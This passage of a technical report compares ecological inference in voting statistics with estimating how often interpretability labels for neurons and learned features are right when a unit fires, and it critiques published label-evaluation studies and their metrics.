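Since nobody can check the assumption directly, McCartan and Kuriwaki calculate how large an error a missing variable could cause. The error is at most S·C₁·C₂, where S is calculated from the data, C₁ measures how much of the remaining variation in the outcome the missing variable would explain, and C₂ measures, roughly, how closely it follows the share of members. An analyst can't know C₁ and C₂ for a missing variable but can compare them with the values for variables in the data. In North Carolina, leaving out any one of those variables changed the estimated racial gap by less than 10 points, and a missing variable would have to be far stronger than all of them to make the gap disappear. The estimated gap was still about 10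 points too high.

### Bounds under weaker assumptions

An analyst can also state an assumption and report every value consistent with both it and the data, rather than a single number. Economists call this partial identification. Cross and Manski extended the old bounds to further quantities in 2002. King, who invented the disputed point estimates, later worked with Jiang and colleagues to look for assumptions that would narrow the bounds (*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, 2018).

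The example shows how this works. Let u be the members' turnout in the 80% precinct minus their turnout in the 20% precinct, and let v be the same difference for outsiders. Solving the two precincts' equations gives an overall turnout among members of

0.7 − (4/15)(u + v).

Goodman's regression sets u and v to zero, while the neighbourhood model sets both to 0.24. Someone who finds neither assumption believable might still accept that each group's turnout differs by no more than 10 points between the two precincts, or that members vote at least as often as outsiders in both precincts.

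| Assumption | Members' turnout | Outsiders' turnout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42–82% | 18–58% |
| Members vote at least as often as outsiders in each precinct | 57–82% | 18–43% |
| Each group's turnout differs by at most 10 points between precincts | 65–75% | 25–35% |
| Neighbourhood model | 57% | 43% |
| Goodman's regression | 70% | 30% |

The formula also shows how wrong Goodman's assumption would have to be for the conclusion to fail. Members and outsiders could have had the same overall turnout only if u and v averaged 37.5 points. A reader who knows the district can judge whether that is plausible more easily than they can judge the 70% estimate alone.

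Cho and Manski recommend starting from the bounds because people who disagree about every assumption can still agree on them. McCartan and Kuriwaki object that the bounds are often too wide to be useful, and that the ranges for different groups almost always overlap. Both are right, but the width of the bounds also shows how much of a precise answer would come from the assumption instead of the data.

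### Learning from label proportions

Machine learning has its own version of the problem, called learning from label proportions. An engineer has several bags of items and knows what share of each bag belongs to some class, but not which items do. The aim is to label each item. This is possible only because the engineer can inspect the items themselves, whereas the ballots of a precinct's voters are secret.

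Suppose that 80% of the emails in one mailbox are spam and 20% in another, and that the word "prize" appears in 62% of the first mailbox's emails and 38% of the second's. If the word's rate in spam is the same in both mailboxes, and so is its rate in ordinary mail, then by Goodman's arithmetic the word appears in 70% of spam and 30% of ordinary mail. A single email that contains "prize" is therefore spam with probability 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.62, or about 90%, in the first mailbox, and 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.38, or about 37%, in the second.

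This works well only under three conditions. The mailboxes must contain different shares of spam, because otherwise the two equations are the same. Spam in one mailbox must resemble spam in the other, which is Goodman's assumption again. And spam must differ from ordinary mail in enough ways to push the probabilities close to 0 or 1. A single word leaves the second mailbox's email in doubt even when the other two conditions hold.

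A common way to train a classifier on such data is to adjust it until its average prediction for each bag matches the known share. A classifier can do this without distinguishing between emails in the same bag. For example, if it recognises the recipient's name, it could give every email in the first mailbox a probability of 80% and every email in the second 20%. It would match both shares exactly, just as the neighbourhood model matches both precincts.

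### Some individual data

After criticizing regression, Freedman and colleagues favored surveys and did not recommend their own model as a replacement. Surveys start from individuals, and researchers can validate them. Without surveys, they thought, there might be no reliable answer about how ethnic groups vote. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* also suggests using survey data to assist the models where it exists. Often it doesn't, and Cho notes that aggregate figures are among the few reliable sources for historical questions and for volatile subjects such as race.

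Even a small amount of individual data can help choose between models. Suppose an interviewer picks 100 of the 200 members in the 20% precinct at random and finds out whether each of them voted. Goodman's regression predicts about 70 voters among them and the neighbourhood model about 38, while random sampling would typically change the count by only three or four. The interviews could thus rule out at least one of the two models, which could not be distinguished by any number of precinct totals on the same line. The choice of precinct matters, because in the 80% precinct the predictions are 70 and 62, and 100 interviews might not separate them.

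## Is reading a label off one activation an ecological inference?

Each term in the voting example has a counterpart for the "poisons" neuron. A token corresponds to a voter, and a type of text, such as chemistry texts, corresponds to a precinct. Firing corresponds to belonging to the group, and the presence of the concept corresponds to having voted. The symbols carry over too, except that the base rate, written b in the earlier formula for precision, is now T.

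| Symbol | In a precinct | In a type of text |
|---|---|---|
| X | Members' share of residents | Share of tokens on which the neuron fires |
| T | Overall turnout | Base rate of the concept |
| b | Turnout among members | Precision |
| w | Turnout among outsiders | Share of silent tokens at which the concept is present |

The identity T = bX + w(1 − X) holds for tokens as it does for voters, so someone who knows only X and T and wants the precision must make a true ecological inference. But people who use labels are rarely in that position. Some already know the precision and want to judge a single firing, and many have no figures but could get them by reading the text.

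### The "poisons" table without its inner cells

Suppose the readers had reported only that the neuron fires on 1,000 of the million tokens and that 800 of the million are about poisons. At most 800 of the firings could then be on tokens about poisons, so the precision is at most 80%. It could also be zero, because all 800 could be among the 999,000 tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire. The true precision is 60%, but these totals give no reason to prefer that value to any other between 0 and 80%.

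The lower bound on b is above zero only if X + T is greater than 1, because then the two groups are too large not to overlap. King's mostly Hispanic precinct in Pennsylvania met this condition. For a concept found at 0.08% of tokens, the neuron would have to fire on more than 99.92% of all tokens, which would make it useless as a detector. When firing and the concept are both rare, the lower bound is always zero. Dividing the text into types doesn't raise it unless, within one of the types, the two are common enough for their shares to add up to more than 1.

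The upper bound, T/X, is more useful. If a neuron fires on 1% of tokens and the concept in its label occurs on 0.1%, the label is wrong for at least nine in ten firings, however high its score.

### Estimating precision from types of text

With totals for several types of text, an analyst could try the estimators that political scientists use. No published study appears to have done this with neuron labels, but it is easy to see what would happen in the example. Suppose the million tokens come from chemistry texts and advice forums:

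| | Chemistry texts | Advice forums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Firings | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Tokens about poisons | 600 | 200 | 800 |

All 500 firings in the chemistry texts could be right, but at most 200 of those in the forums could be, so the upper bound on overall precision falls from 80% to 70%.

Goodman's regression fits a line through the two text types. X is 0.5% in chemistry texts and about 0.06% in forums, while T is 0.6% and about 0.02%. The line has a slope of 1.3 and gives a precision of 130% at X = 1. The neighbourhood model assumes that poisons are equally common on firing and silent tokens within each type, so it gives a precision of 0.6% in chemistry texts, 0.02% in forums and 0.3% overall.

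An analyst could also assume only the direction of a relation, as *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) proposes for neighbourhood data. Here it seems safe to assume that within each type, poisons are at least as common where the neuron fires as where it doesn't. Precision in each type is then at least the base rate, which raises the lower bound from zero to 0.3%.

| Method | Overall precision |
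|---|---|
| Bounds from the overall totals | 0–80% |
| Bounds from the totals for each type | 0–70% |
| The same, with poisons at least as common on firings | 0.3–70% |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.3% |
| Goodman's regression | 130% |
| Reading all 1,000 firings | 60% |

Suppose the readers find that the label is right for 490 of the 500 firings in chemistry texts but only 110 of the 500 in forums, perhaps because people there call relationships toxic. Precision is then 98% where the neuron fires often and 22% where it fires rarely. This is aggregation bias, and a better estimator would not remove it. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* concludes that every method fails when the rates still vary with X after the analyst has accounted for known differences.

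Rare firing also makes regression worse because the line has to extend far beyond the data. In an election, some precincts consist almost entirely of members, so the line doesn't have to extend far to reach X = 1. Here both points lie within half a percentage point of X = 0, and the method extends the line across the rest of the range. If the readers had marked 700 poison tokens in the chemistry texts instead of 600, the estimate would have risen from 130% to about 152%.

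### Known counts and the wrong context

Once the readers have marked every token, every inner cell is known for these million tokens, so there is nothing left to estimate. A person can still go wrong by applying the overall figure of 60% to a firing in a forum. That figure is correct, but it averages 98% and 22%, and the rate for forums is 22%, so the label is more likely wrong than right about a firing there. Applying the national rate of black illiteracy to the Middle Atlantic division would be the same mistake.

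Overall precision also depends on the mixture of texts, because it is the average of the precisions in each type of text, weighted by the number of firings there. If someone measures it on the million tokens and then uses the neuron on a service where 90% of firings come from forum-like text, precision falls to 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 98%, or about 30%, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

To correct this mistake, the user has to know that forums differ from chemistry texts and have separate counts for each. More tokens from the same mixture or a better estimator would not correct it.

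### From a frequency to one firing

Suppose the neuron fires in a forum post about a dog that has eaten chocolate. The label's precision in forum posts is 22%, but posts about pets may well mention poisons more often than posts about marriages do. Precision may also vary with the strength of the firing and the word it falls on. The firing belongs to all these contexts at once, and each could have a different precision.

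Narrower contexts describe the case better but contain fewer firings to count. If the 500 firings in forums divide evenly among 50 topics, each topic has ten. A precision of 22% estimated from ten firings has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The narrowest context contains only the firing in question, so its frequency is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the post is about poisons at that point.

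As with turnout, even an exact rate for the best context settles a single case only if it is 0 or 100%. At a precision of 22%, a user who accepted the label for every such firing would be right 22% of the time, which is a sensible basis for a bet on this one. This limit remains when the table is complete, so hidden cells don't cause it.

### Where the comparison with voting fails

Election analysts work from totals because the law keeps ballots secret. McCartan and Kuriwaki mention the case where much is known about each voter from voter files or surveys, but the vote itself is visible only as a precinct total. Researchers studying a neuron don't have this restriction. They can run the network again, record the activation at every token and read the text around it. If a label's precision is unknown, it is usually because nobody has checked.

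Precision is what matters when the neuron has just fired, and a reader can estimate it from a small sample. If they read 100 of the 1,000 firings, chosen at random, the estimate will usually be within ten percentage points of the true 60%. That is far narrower than the range of 0 to 80% from the totals. If the question concerns forums, they can read 100 firings from forums instead. The hit rate is harder to measure because it depends on the tokens the neuron missed. Only 200 of the 999,000 silent tokens are about poisons, so a reader would go through about 5,000 tokens to find each one.

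Examining a neuron's mistaken firings can also suggest their cause. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) examines a neuron labelled "cross_walk" in a network that classifies photographs of scenes. The neuron also fired on images from searches for "central_reservation", "road and car" and "fire_hydrant", and the researchers conjecture that other parts of the road triggered it.

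The comparison also assumes that both margins are known. Election offices publish overall turnout, but nobody publishes how many tokens in a corpus are about poisons, so someone has to mark them. If the network has run on the same text, that person can fill in the inner cells as well. A label user would have only the margins mainly when they come from different places, such as a firing rate from a catalogue of learned features and a base rate from a study of some other text. Even the bounds then hold only if the two texts have the same make-up.

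The evidence behind most labels is a selected sample of strongly activating inputs, rather than a margin. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes such inputs as a source of hypotheses about what makes a component activate. Suppose the 20 strongest firings of the "poisons" neuron are all correct. Then at least 20 of its 1,000 firings are correct, so its precision is at least 2%. We can't assume the other 980 are as accurate, because weaker firings are often less accurate, as they were for the Arabic feature. A pollster who interviewed only the most committed members of a group would have the same problem, and interviewing more of those members wouldn't fix it.

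Reading a passage may not be enough to check some labels. A reader can see whether a passage is about arsenic, but not always whether its writer intended to deceive anyone. If a neuron is labeled "intent to deceive", researchers may be unable to observe whether the label is correct for each firing, or what the base rate is. They would then know less than the election analyst, who at least knows the turnout. Researchers can build test cases in which they know the intent, for instance by instructing a model to lie. But these cases are a separate context, and precision on them may differ from precision in ordinary use as much as precision on chemistry texts differs from precision on forums.

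### Precision from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate

Researchers often test a label on two separate collections, one with the concept and one without. This gives a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, but no base rate, because the researchers chose the size of each collection. The precision formula from the "poisons" example needs all three. Of the inputs that the neuron meets in use, a share hT are right firings and a share f(1 − T) are wrong ones, so

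b = hT / [hT + f(1 − T)].

This is Bayes' theorem. It is easier to use as a ratio of right firings to wrong ones:

right / wrong = (h / f) × T / (1 − T).

The test results affect the odds that a firing is correct only through h/f, and the rest depends on where someone uses the neuron. For the "poisons" neuron, h/f is about 1,870, but correct firings outnumber wrong ones by only 1.5 to 1 because poisons are so rare.

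Brain imaging researchers face the same problem when they see activity in a brain region and conclude that the person is engaged in a particular mental process, such as anticipating a reward, as they sometimes do. They call this reverse inference. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* explains it with the same theorem and notes that the base rate must be how often the process occurs in the task the person is doing. A region's record across all experiments is not enough, just as a neuron's record across all texts is not enough for interpreting an activation on forum text.

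Precision also remains sensitive to a bad label when the neuron rarely fires, but some other scores do not. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated a neuron that matched a concept perfectly, then removed half of the concept's labels, so half the firings counted as wrong. Precision fell by about 0.5 whatever the firing rate. Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which firing and label agree, fell by 0.25 when the neuron fired on half of the inputs, but only by 0.0005 when it fired on one in a thousand.

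### The buffet neuron

A group at Kansas State University has published hit rates and false-alarm rates for many neurons, so the formula can be tried on real data. The group's method began with *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene and labelled the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. For each neuron, a program compared images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum with images that activated it to 20% or less, and searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia concepts for one that separated them. The researchers then downloaded images from a Google search for the label and counted the label as confirmed if the neuron fired on at least 80% of them, "regardless of how much or how often it activates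 for non-target images".

That rule uses only the hit rate. One confirmed label is "central_reservation", the strip between the two sides of a main road. The neuron fires on 95.5% of images from a search for that label and on 85.0% of images from the other searches. The ratio of these rates, h/f, is about 1.1, so a firing is almost no evidence that an image shows a central reservation.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, rightly argued that a high hit rate is only half of what a user needs. They wanted to give each label an "error margin" that would tell the user how likely the label is to be true when the neuron fires. They measured how often neurons fire on images without the concept, at four thresholds, first on Google images and then on ADE20K, a public collection of annotated photographs. For the neuron with the label "buffet",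 they found a hit rate of 83.6% when any activation above zero counts as firing. They gave no hit rate for the higher thresholds, but it can't be more than 83.6%, since an image that passes a higher threshold also passes the lowest. With a base rate of 1%, the formula gives an upper limit on precision for each threshold:

| Threshold (share of maximum activation) | False alarms, Google | False alarms, ADE20K | Precision at a 1% base rate, from the Google figures |
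|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 32.7% | 40.1% | 2.5% |
| Above 20% | 12.4% | 25.8% | at most 6.4% |
| Above 40% | 3.7% | 9.5% | at most 19% |
| Above 60% | 0.8% | 1.8% | at most 51% |

At the lowest threshold, if one image in a hundred shows a buffet, 39 of every 40 firings are on images without one. A firing still raises the probability of a buffet from 1% to 2.5%. The totals alone give a similar figure, because the neuron would fire on 33% of all images, so T/X is 3%.

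The paper instead concludes from the second row that if the neuron reaches 20% of its maximum, the network has detected a buffet, and "this detection is wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases". But 12.374% is the share of images without a buffet on which the neuron fires. The share of firings that are wrong is at least 93.6% if 1% of images show buffets. The paper's statement would be true only if at least 51% of the images showed buffets.

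False-alarm rates also differ between the two collections. The researchers expected rates on ADE20K to be no higher than those on Google images. They were right for many labels, but at the 20% threshold the rate for "buffet" doubled. A false-alarm rate is a group figure too, and it can change with the context as precision does. Some of the differences may come from the test images. The researchers sorted the Google images by search term, and a photograph from a search for "road" can easily contain a building. Workers had checked the ADE20K images for each concept, and on those images the false-alarm rate for the pair of neurons labelled "building" was 11.5%, against 43.4% on Google images.

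The study's most promising result is that requiring several neurons to fire together reduces false alarms much more than it reduces hits. Neuron 22 fires on 99.4% of skyscraper images and 54.9% of others. Neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 fire together on 80.6% of skyscraper images and 13.1% of others. If 1% of images show skyscrapers, using the group instead of neuron 22 alone raises precision from 1.8% to 5.9%. If 10% do, which is more plausible for photographs of cities, precision rises from 17% to 41%.

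### The group's papers since then

Dalal and colleagues repeat the claim about buffets word for word in their 2026 journal article, which combines several of the group's earlier papers. They also say that the method achieves high precision as well as a high hit rate.

The article is unclear about what counts as firing. One of its tables gives 89.0% and 72.3% for the "building" neuron as the shares of images above 80% of maximum activation, and another gives the same numbers as the shares above zero. Zero must be the right threshold. According to the 2023 paper, 80% of the maximum for the "cross_walk" neuron is 8.72. On the article's held-out crosswalk images, the median activation is 4.13, so at least half fall below that level, yet 91% count as firing. The published hit rates therefore include much weaker activations than the tables' captions suggest.

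*Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a tutorial chapter by the group (Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues), redefines "error margin", previously a false-alarm rate, as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The new margin doesn't determine precision either. A neuron with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40% has the same margin as one with rates of 51% and 1%, but at a 1% base rate the first has a precision of 2% and the second 34%.

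Other papers by the group rely on a hit rate and a rank test. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) applied the method to a network trained on another collection of photographs, SUN2012. It confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks images by activation and checks whether images of the labelled concept tend to rank higher than the others. The test only detects some association, so a neuron can pass even if most of the images that activate it don't show the concept. The "fence" neuron passed with a p-value of 0.0006. In the larger set of images used to confirm its label, it reportedly fired on 98.75% of fence images and 77.85% of other images. If one image in five shows a fence, a firing raises the probability of a fence from 20% to only 24%.

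At a base rate of 1%, the precision of the 32 confirmed labels would range from 1.2% for "pole, handrail" to 3.8% for "dishwasher". This assumes that the second rate is a false-alarm rate, as it was in the earlier papers. But the text of the SUN2012 study defines it as the share of the concept's own images on which a different neuron fires. If the researchers measured that, precision can't be calculated from their results.

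The most recent work also tests for association. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tested 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a visual property, such as a type of texture, and validated 13,164 of them. They used the Mann–Whitney test together with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that an image with the property activates the neuron more strongly than an image without it, minus the probability of the reverse. Cliff's delta improves on a p-value alone because it measures the strength of the association. But because it compares one image with the property to one without it, it doesn't depend on how common the property is.

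Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, extended the method to three-second music clips. They confirm a label if at least half of the clips that fit it activate the neuron to 60% of its maximum, and then apply the rank test. They could easily have added precision. The labels combine tags such as "Soft" and "Melodic", which a program assigns by fixed rules. "Soft", for example, goes to roughly the quietest quarter of the training clips. The researchers therefore know which clips fit the label and which make the neuron fire, so they would only have to count how many of the firings fit the label to get the precision on their validation clips.

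## How often is the label right when the neuron fires?

Researchers can measure how often a label is right by collecting a neuron's firings and checking each one against the label. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 for GPT-2 XL, using the labels that GPT-4 had written for Bills and colleagues. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with a label score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the network's neurons. Only half of the firings in their test fit the label.

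### Three hundred well-scored labels

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one into a sentence. These sentences tested whether the neuron fires when the label predicts it should. To find firings that the label doesn't cover, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each string fit the label. The researchers then checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and threw out the wrong or ambiguous ones. Any activation above zero counted as a firing.

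On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that contained the labelled concept, which this report calls the hit rate, and 50% of their firings fit the label, which it calls precision. The paper calls the first figure "precision" and the second "recall", but their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.56 either way. When the researchers randomly paired neurons with labels from other neurons, F1 was zero, so GPT-4's labels do contain real information.

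The mistakes are often hard to make sense of. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labeled "color-related words", fired on "violet", missed "magenta", and fired in a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery.

We can't treat 50% as the precision on ordinary text. The paper's formula includes firings on sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote to contain the concept, and counts them all as right. Suppose a neuron fires on 13 of the 20 sentences written for it, and the test adds 20 firings from the corpus. If half of the 33 firings fit the label, only three or four of the 20 from the corpus do. On the other hand, a threshold of zero counts even the faintest activations as firings, and a stricter threshold might well have given a higher figure. Precision also depends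 on how common the concept is in ordinary text, which we can't learn from a test set built so that half of it contains the concept.

Among the 300 neurons, labels with higher scores did not have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). All of these scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak, so a label with a score of 0.9 may still be better than one with a score of 0.2. But someone who considers only high-scoring labels gains nothing by picking the highest. Huang and colleagues explain that a rare error, like the one in their "2000 and 2001" example, almost never turns up in the ten passages that determine the score. Their own test would include "2001" in half of the sentences for that label.

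They also trained a probe to detect a concept from the activations of several neurons with similar labels. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73. But a probe on 16 randomly chosen neurons from one layer reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by label helped little.

A further experiment tested whether the network uses what the label describes. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation on this prompt with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They made similar swaps on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming capital cities, using concepts that cover 27% of all the labels.

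On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though those with labels about numbers had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test inputs had a far larger effect, but it still took hundreds of them, and swapping a single neuron never changed the answer. The labels could still be right, because if hundreds of neurons carry the same fact, changing one leaves the others in place. But a neuron can fire exactly as its label describes and make no visible difference to what the model writes.

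### Strong firings and weak ones

If labels describe strong firings well and weak ones badly, the harm depends on how much the weak firings affect the network's output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured this effect in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers set one neuron to zero at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed for each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by how strongly each activated the neuron and added up the changes, starting with the strongest activation.

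| Images included, strongest first | Number of images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 15 | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 31% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 77% |

An image among the top 100 matters about 7.6 times as much as the average image, but 100 images are so few that a label based on them describes only 1.5% of what the neuron does. One popular labelling method uses just the top 15.

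A neuron can also respond to a different subject when it fires more weakly. Neuron 136 in one of the last layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Methods based on the top images give it a label about snow, but when it fires at moderate strength, the image could show a dog and no snow. Oikarinen and Weng instead propose labels that are weighted sums of the probabilities that the image contains each concept. The label for this neuron begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

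They tested such labels on 10,000 held-out images that were not chosen for activating the neuron. Three earlier methods, which give one description per neuron, had average correlations with the real activations of 0.09 to 0.19. The weighted sums reached 0.38. When they replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones, the best method scored 0.07 on a scale where 1 is a perfect substitute and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. Labels that look good on the images that activate a neuron most explain very little of its behaviour across ordinary images.

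Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, came to nearly the opposite view of weak activations in a language model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at every token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also report that neurons exert most of their influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations.

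The two results answer somewhat different questions, because Oikarinen and Weng ranked the inputs of one neuron, while Tigges and colleagues' removal test ranked the neurons on one input. They also added up effects differently. If removing a neuron makes the prediction slightly worse on one image and slightly better on another, Oikarinen and Weng count both changes in full, but the two cancel in an average loss. Counting both gives more weight to the many weak activations. It is also closer to what someone with a single input needs to know, because an opposite change on another input doesn't undo the change on theirs.

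The 2.9% rise in loss is also an average across tokens. The loss could have risen by 2.9% on every token, or it could have nearly quadrupled on one token in 100 and stayed the same on the rest. In the second case, the weak activations would be unimportant for most tokens but essential for predicting those few.

Goodfire's figure also covers only part of one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 28, 2026) reports measurements on 23 open models, 17 of them "dense", meaning they have no experts and use every neuron at every token. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons were needed to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9%.

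| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that a Gemma 3 model needs falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rises about twentyfold. Goodfire's own model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. When its neurons are included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If the rule ranks all the active neurons together, 12% are enough.

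The reply doesn't test any labels, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. But its results show that the dense Gemma needs more than a fifth of all activations to keep the loss within the budget, so a label that holds only for the strongest few percent leaves out many that the model relies on. A label on one token also concerns only one of several hundred thousand contributions to the model's prediction.

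### Predicting firings from a description

Goodfire's evidence on strong firings is much better than anything from 2023. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description from the results. A second model, the judge, then used the description to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, and it was right 95% of the time.

If half of the passages contain a firing, 95% accuracy means the judge recognised at least 90% of those passages, even if it made no mistakes on the random half. So the description fit at least nine in ten of the firing passages, while Huang and colleagues' labels fit five in ten firings. Methods for writing labels improved a great deal between the two studies, but the tests also differ. Tigges and colleagues say they can describe stronger firings more precisely, and Huang and colleagues counted everything above zero. A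 label is also easier to match to a whole passage than to a single word. In a report of a murder trial, a "poisons" neuron might fire on "bottle", and the judge would be right to match the passage to the label because "arsenic" appears two lines later.

In another of their tests, a model predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the description, and the researchers used these predictions in place of the real activations. Removing a neuron worsens the predictions of the model it belongs to, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This figure applies only to strong activations, whereas Oikarinen and Weng's score of 0.07 covers the whole range in a different kind of network, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress alone. The agents could also write text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This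 is good evidence that a description names something that activates the neuron, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

Random text makes such tests easy to pass, because it seldom contains the inputs that show a label to be too broad, like "2001" in Huang and colleagues' example. A neuron that fires only on snake venom could easily pass with the label "poisons". The label is always right when the neuron fires, since venom is a poison, but when the neuron doesn't fire, that is no evidence that the text is free of poisons. The test would have to deliberately include passages about other poisons, such as arsenic, to catch the problem.

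The research group EleutherAI similarly criticized simulation scores for learned features. A simulator given a broad label could mark the word "stop" as active in every context and still get a high correlation, even if the feature fires on "stop" only in some contexts.

We also learn little from tests on random text about firings that are rare in the corpus but common elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues, who report that most neurons have one main mode, describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare tornado mode. The label "Colorado" could be right for nearly every firing in the corpus but wrong for most firings on a service that summarises storm reports. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues similarly that the choice of prompts matters because the purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate new behaviour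 in unexpected situations.

Finally, a description of what makes a neuron fire can leave out how the neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John", whether the prompt is about the Gospel writer or about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's automated label doesn't mention the name.

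### Learned features

Researchers introduced learned features partly because neurons seemed so hard to label. Feature labels do tend to score higher, but the scores are open to doubt. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies of them with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality measures and the scores for automated labels were similar for the trained and random models. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the word it has just read, so a feature can fire on one particular word and get an accurate label. A label can therefore score well even if the model hasn't learned the concept it names.

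A small test from May 2026 had a much worse result. A researcher picked 40 random learned features from a late layer of Gemma 3 27B and had Claude write a label for each one from its five strongest passages. Two other methods produced labels from descriptions of the model's activations on those passages. A newer version of Claude then judged 20 passages per feature. The passages where the feature fired came from those ranked sixth to fifteenth in strength, and the others came from passages that activate different features. All three methods scored close to chance. Comparing word meanings worked no better, and for about 40% of the labels, the passages that activate the feature were less similar to the label than the others were.

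The three passages that activate one feature most strongly are about making money on Redbubble, a site that sells printed goods, and the label based on the top five passages was about Redbubble. But the fourth passage reads like an online honey shop's FAQ page, the seventh is a release note for a software fix, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about an Indian bandit. The researcher later called the split of the passages inadequate, because labels based on the top five will miss what appears in lower-ranked passages.

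That is a flaw if the aim is to find the best possible label. It is still a fair test for someone using labels, since many published labels come from top passages and neurons usually fire more weakly in ordinary use than on those passages. A better reason for caution is that methods with different inputs all failed equally, which could mean that the scoring was at fault, as the researcher acknowledges. With 800 judgments per method, bad luck is unlikely to explain this. But larger tests of features from the same family haven't found scores near chance, and this test deserves less weight than they do.

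*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a unit into several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original unit's activation. The method collects the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and identifies which units in the previous layer were responsible for each activation. It then groups the inputs by these sources and gives each group a subunit connected mainly to its own sources. The paper compares the subunits with the original units and with learned features, which only approximate the original activations.

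These are the results of three tests on a layer of Gemma 3 270M. In detection, a judge uses a unit's label to decide which passages activate the unit. In the intruder test, the judge gets no label and must pick out the one passage in five that doesn't activate the unit, so guessing would score 20. Simulation measures how well a label predicts the strength of activation, and a perfect score is 100.

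| Units | Detection | Intruder | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 62.1 | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| Features from sparse autoencoders | 71.4 to 80.7 | 23.7 to 29.1 | −1.1 to 7.0 |
| DUNE's subunits | 75.9 | 20.8 | 8.3 |

A judge who sees four passages that activate one of the original units can't pick out a fifth any better than by guessing. But these units aren't neurons in the sense of this report. Bağcı and colleagues use the outputs of the layer's last step, each of which is a weighted sum over many hidden neurons, so we would expect them to have mixed meanings. Goodfire tested the hidden neurons themselves, so the poor scores here don't contradict its results.

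Learned features are clearly better than these sums, but simulation scores are low for everything in the table. The labels help a judge decide whether a unit fires somewhere in a passage, but they are nearly useless for predicting how strongly it fires from token to token. The ranking was similar in a vision model, with higher numbers. The correlation between the best single-concept label and the real activations on held-out images averaged 0.10 for the original units, 0.33 for the best autoencoder and 0.34 for DUNE's subunits.

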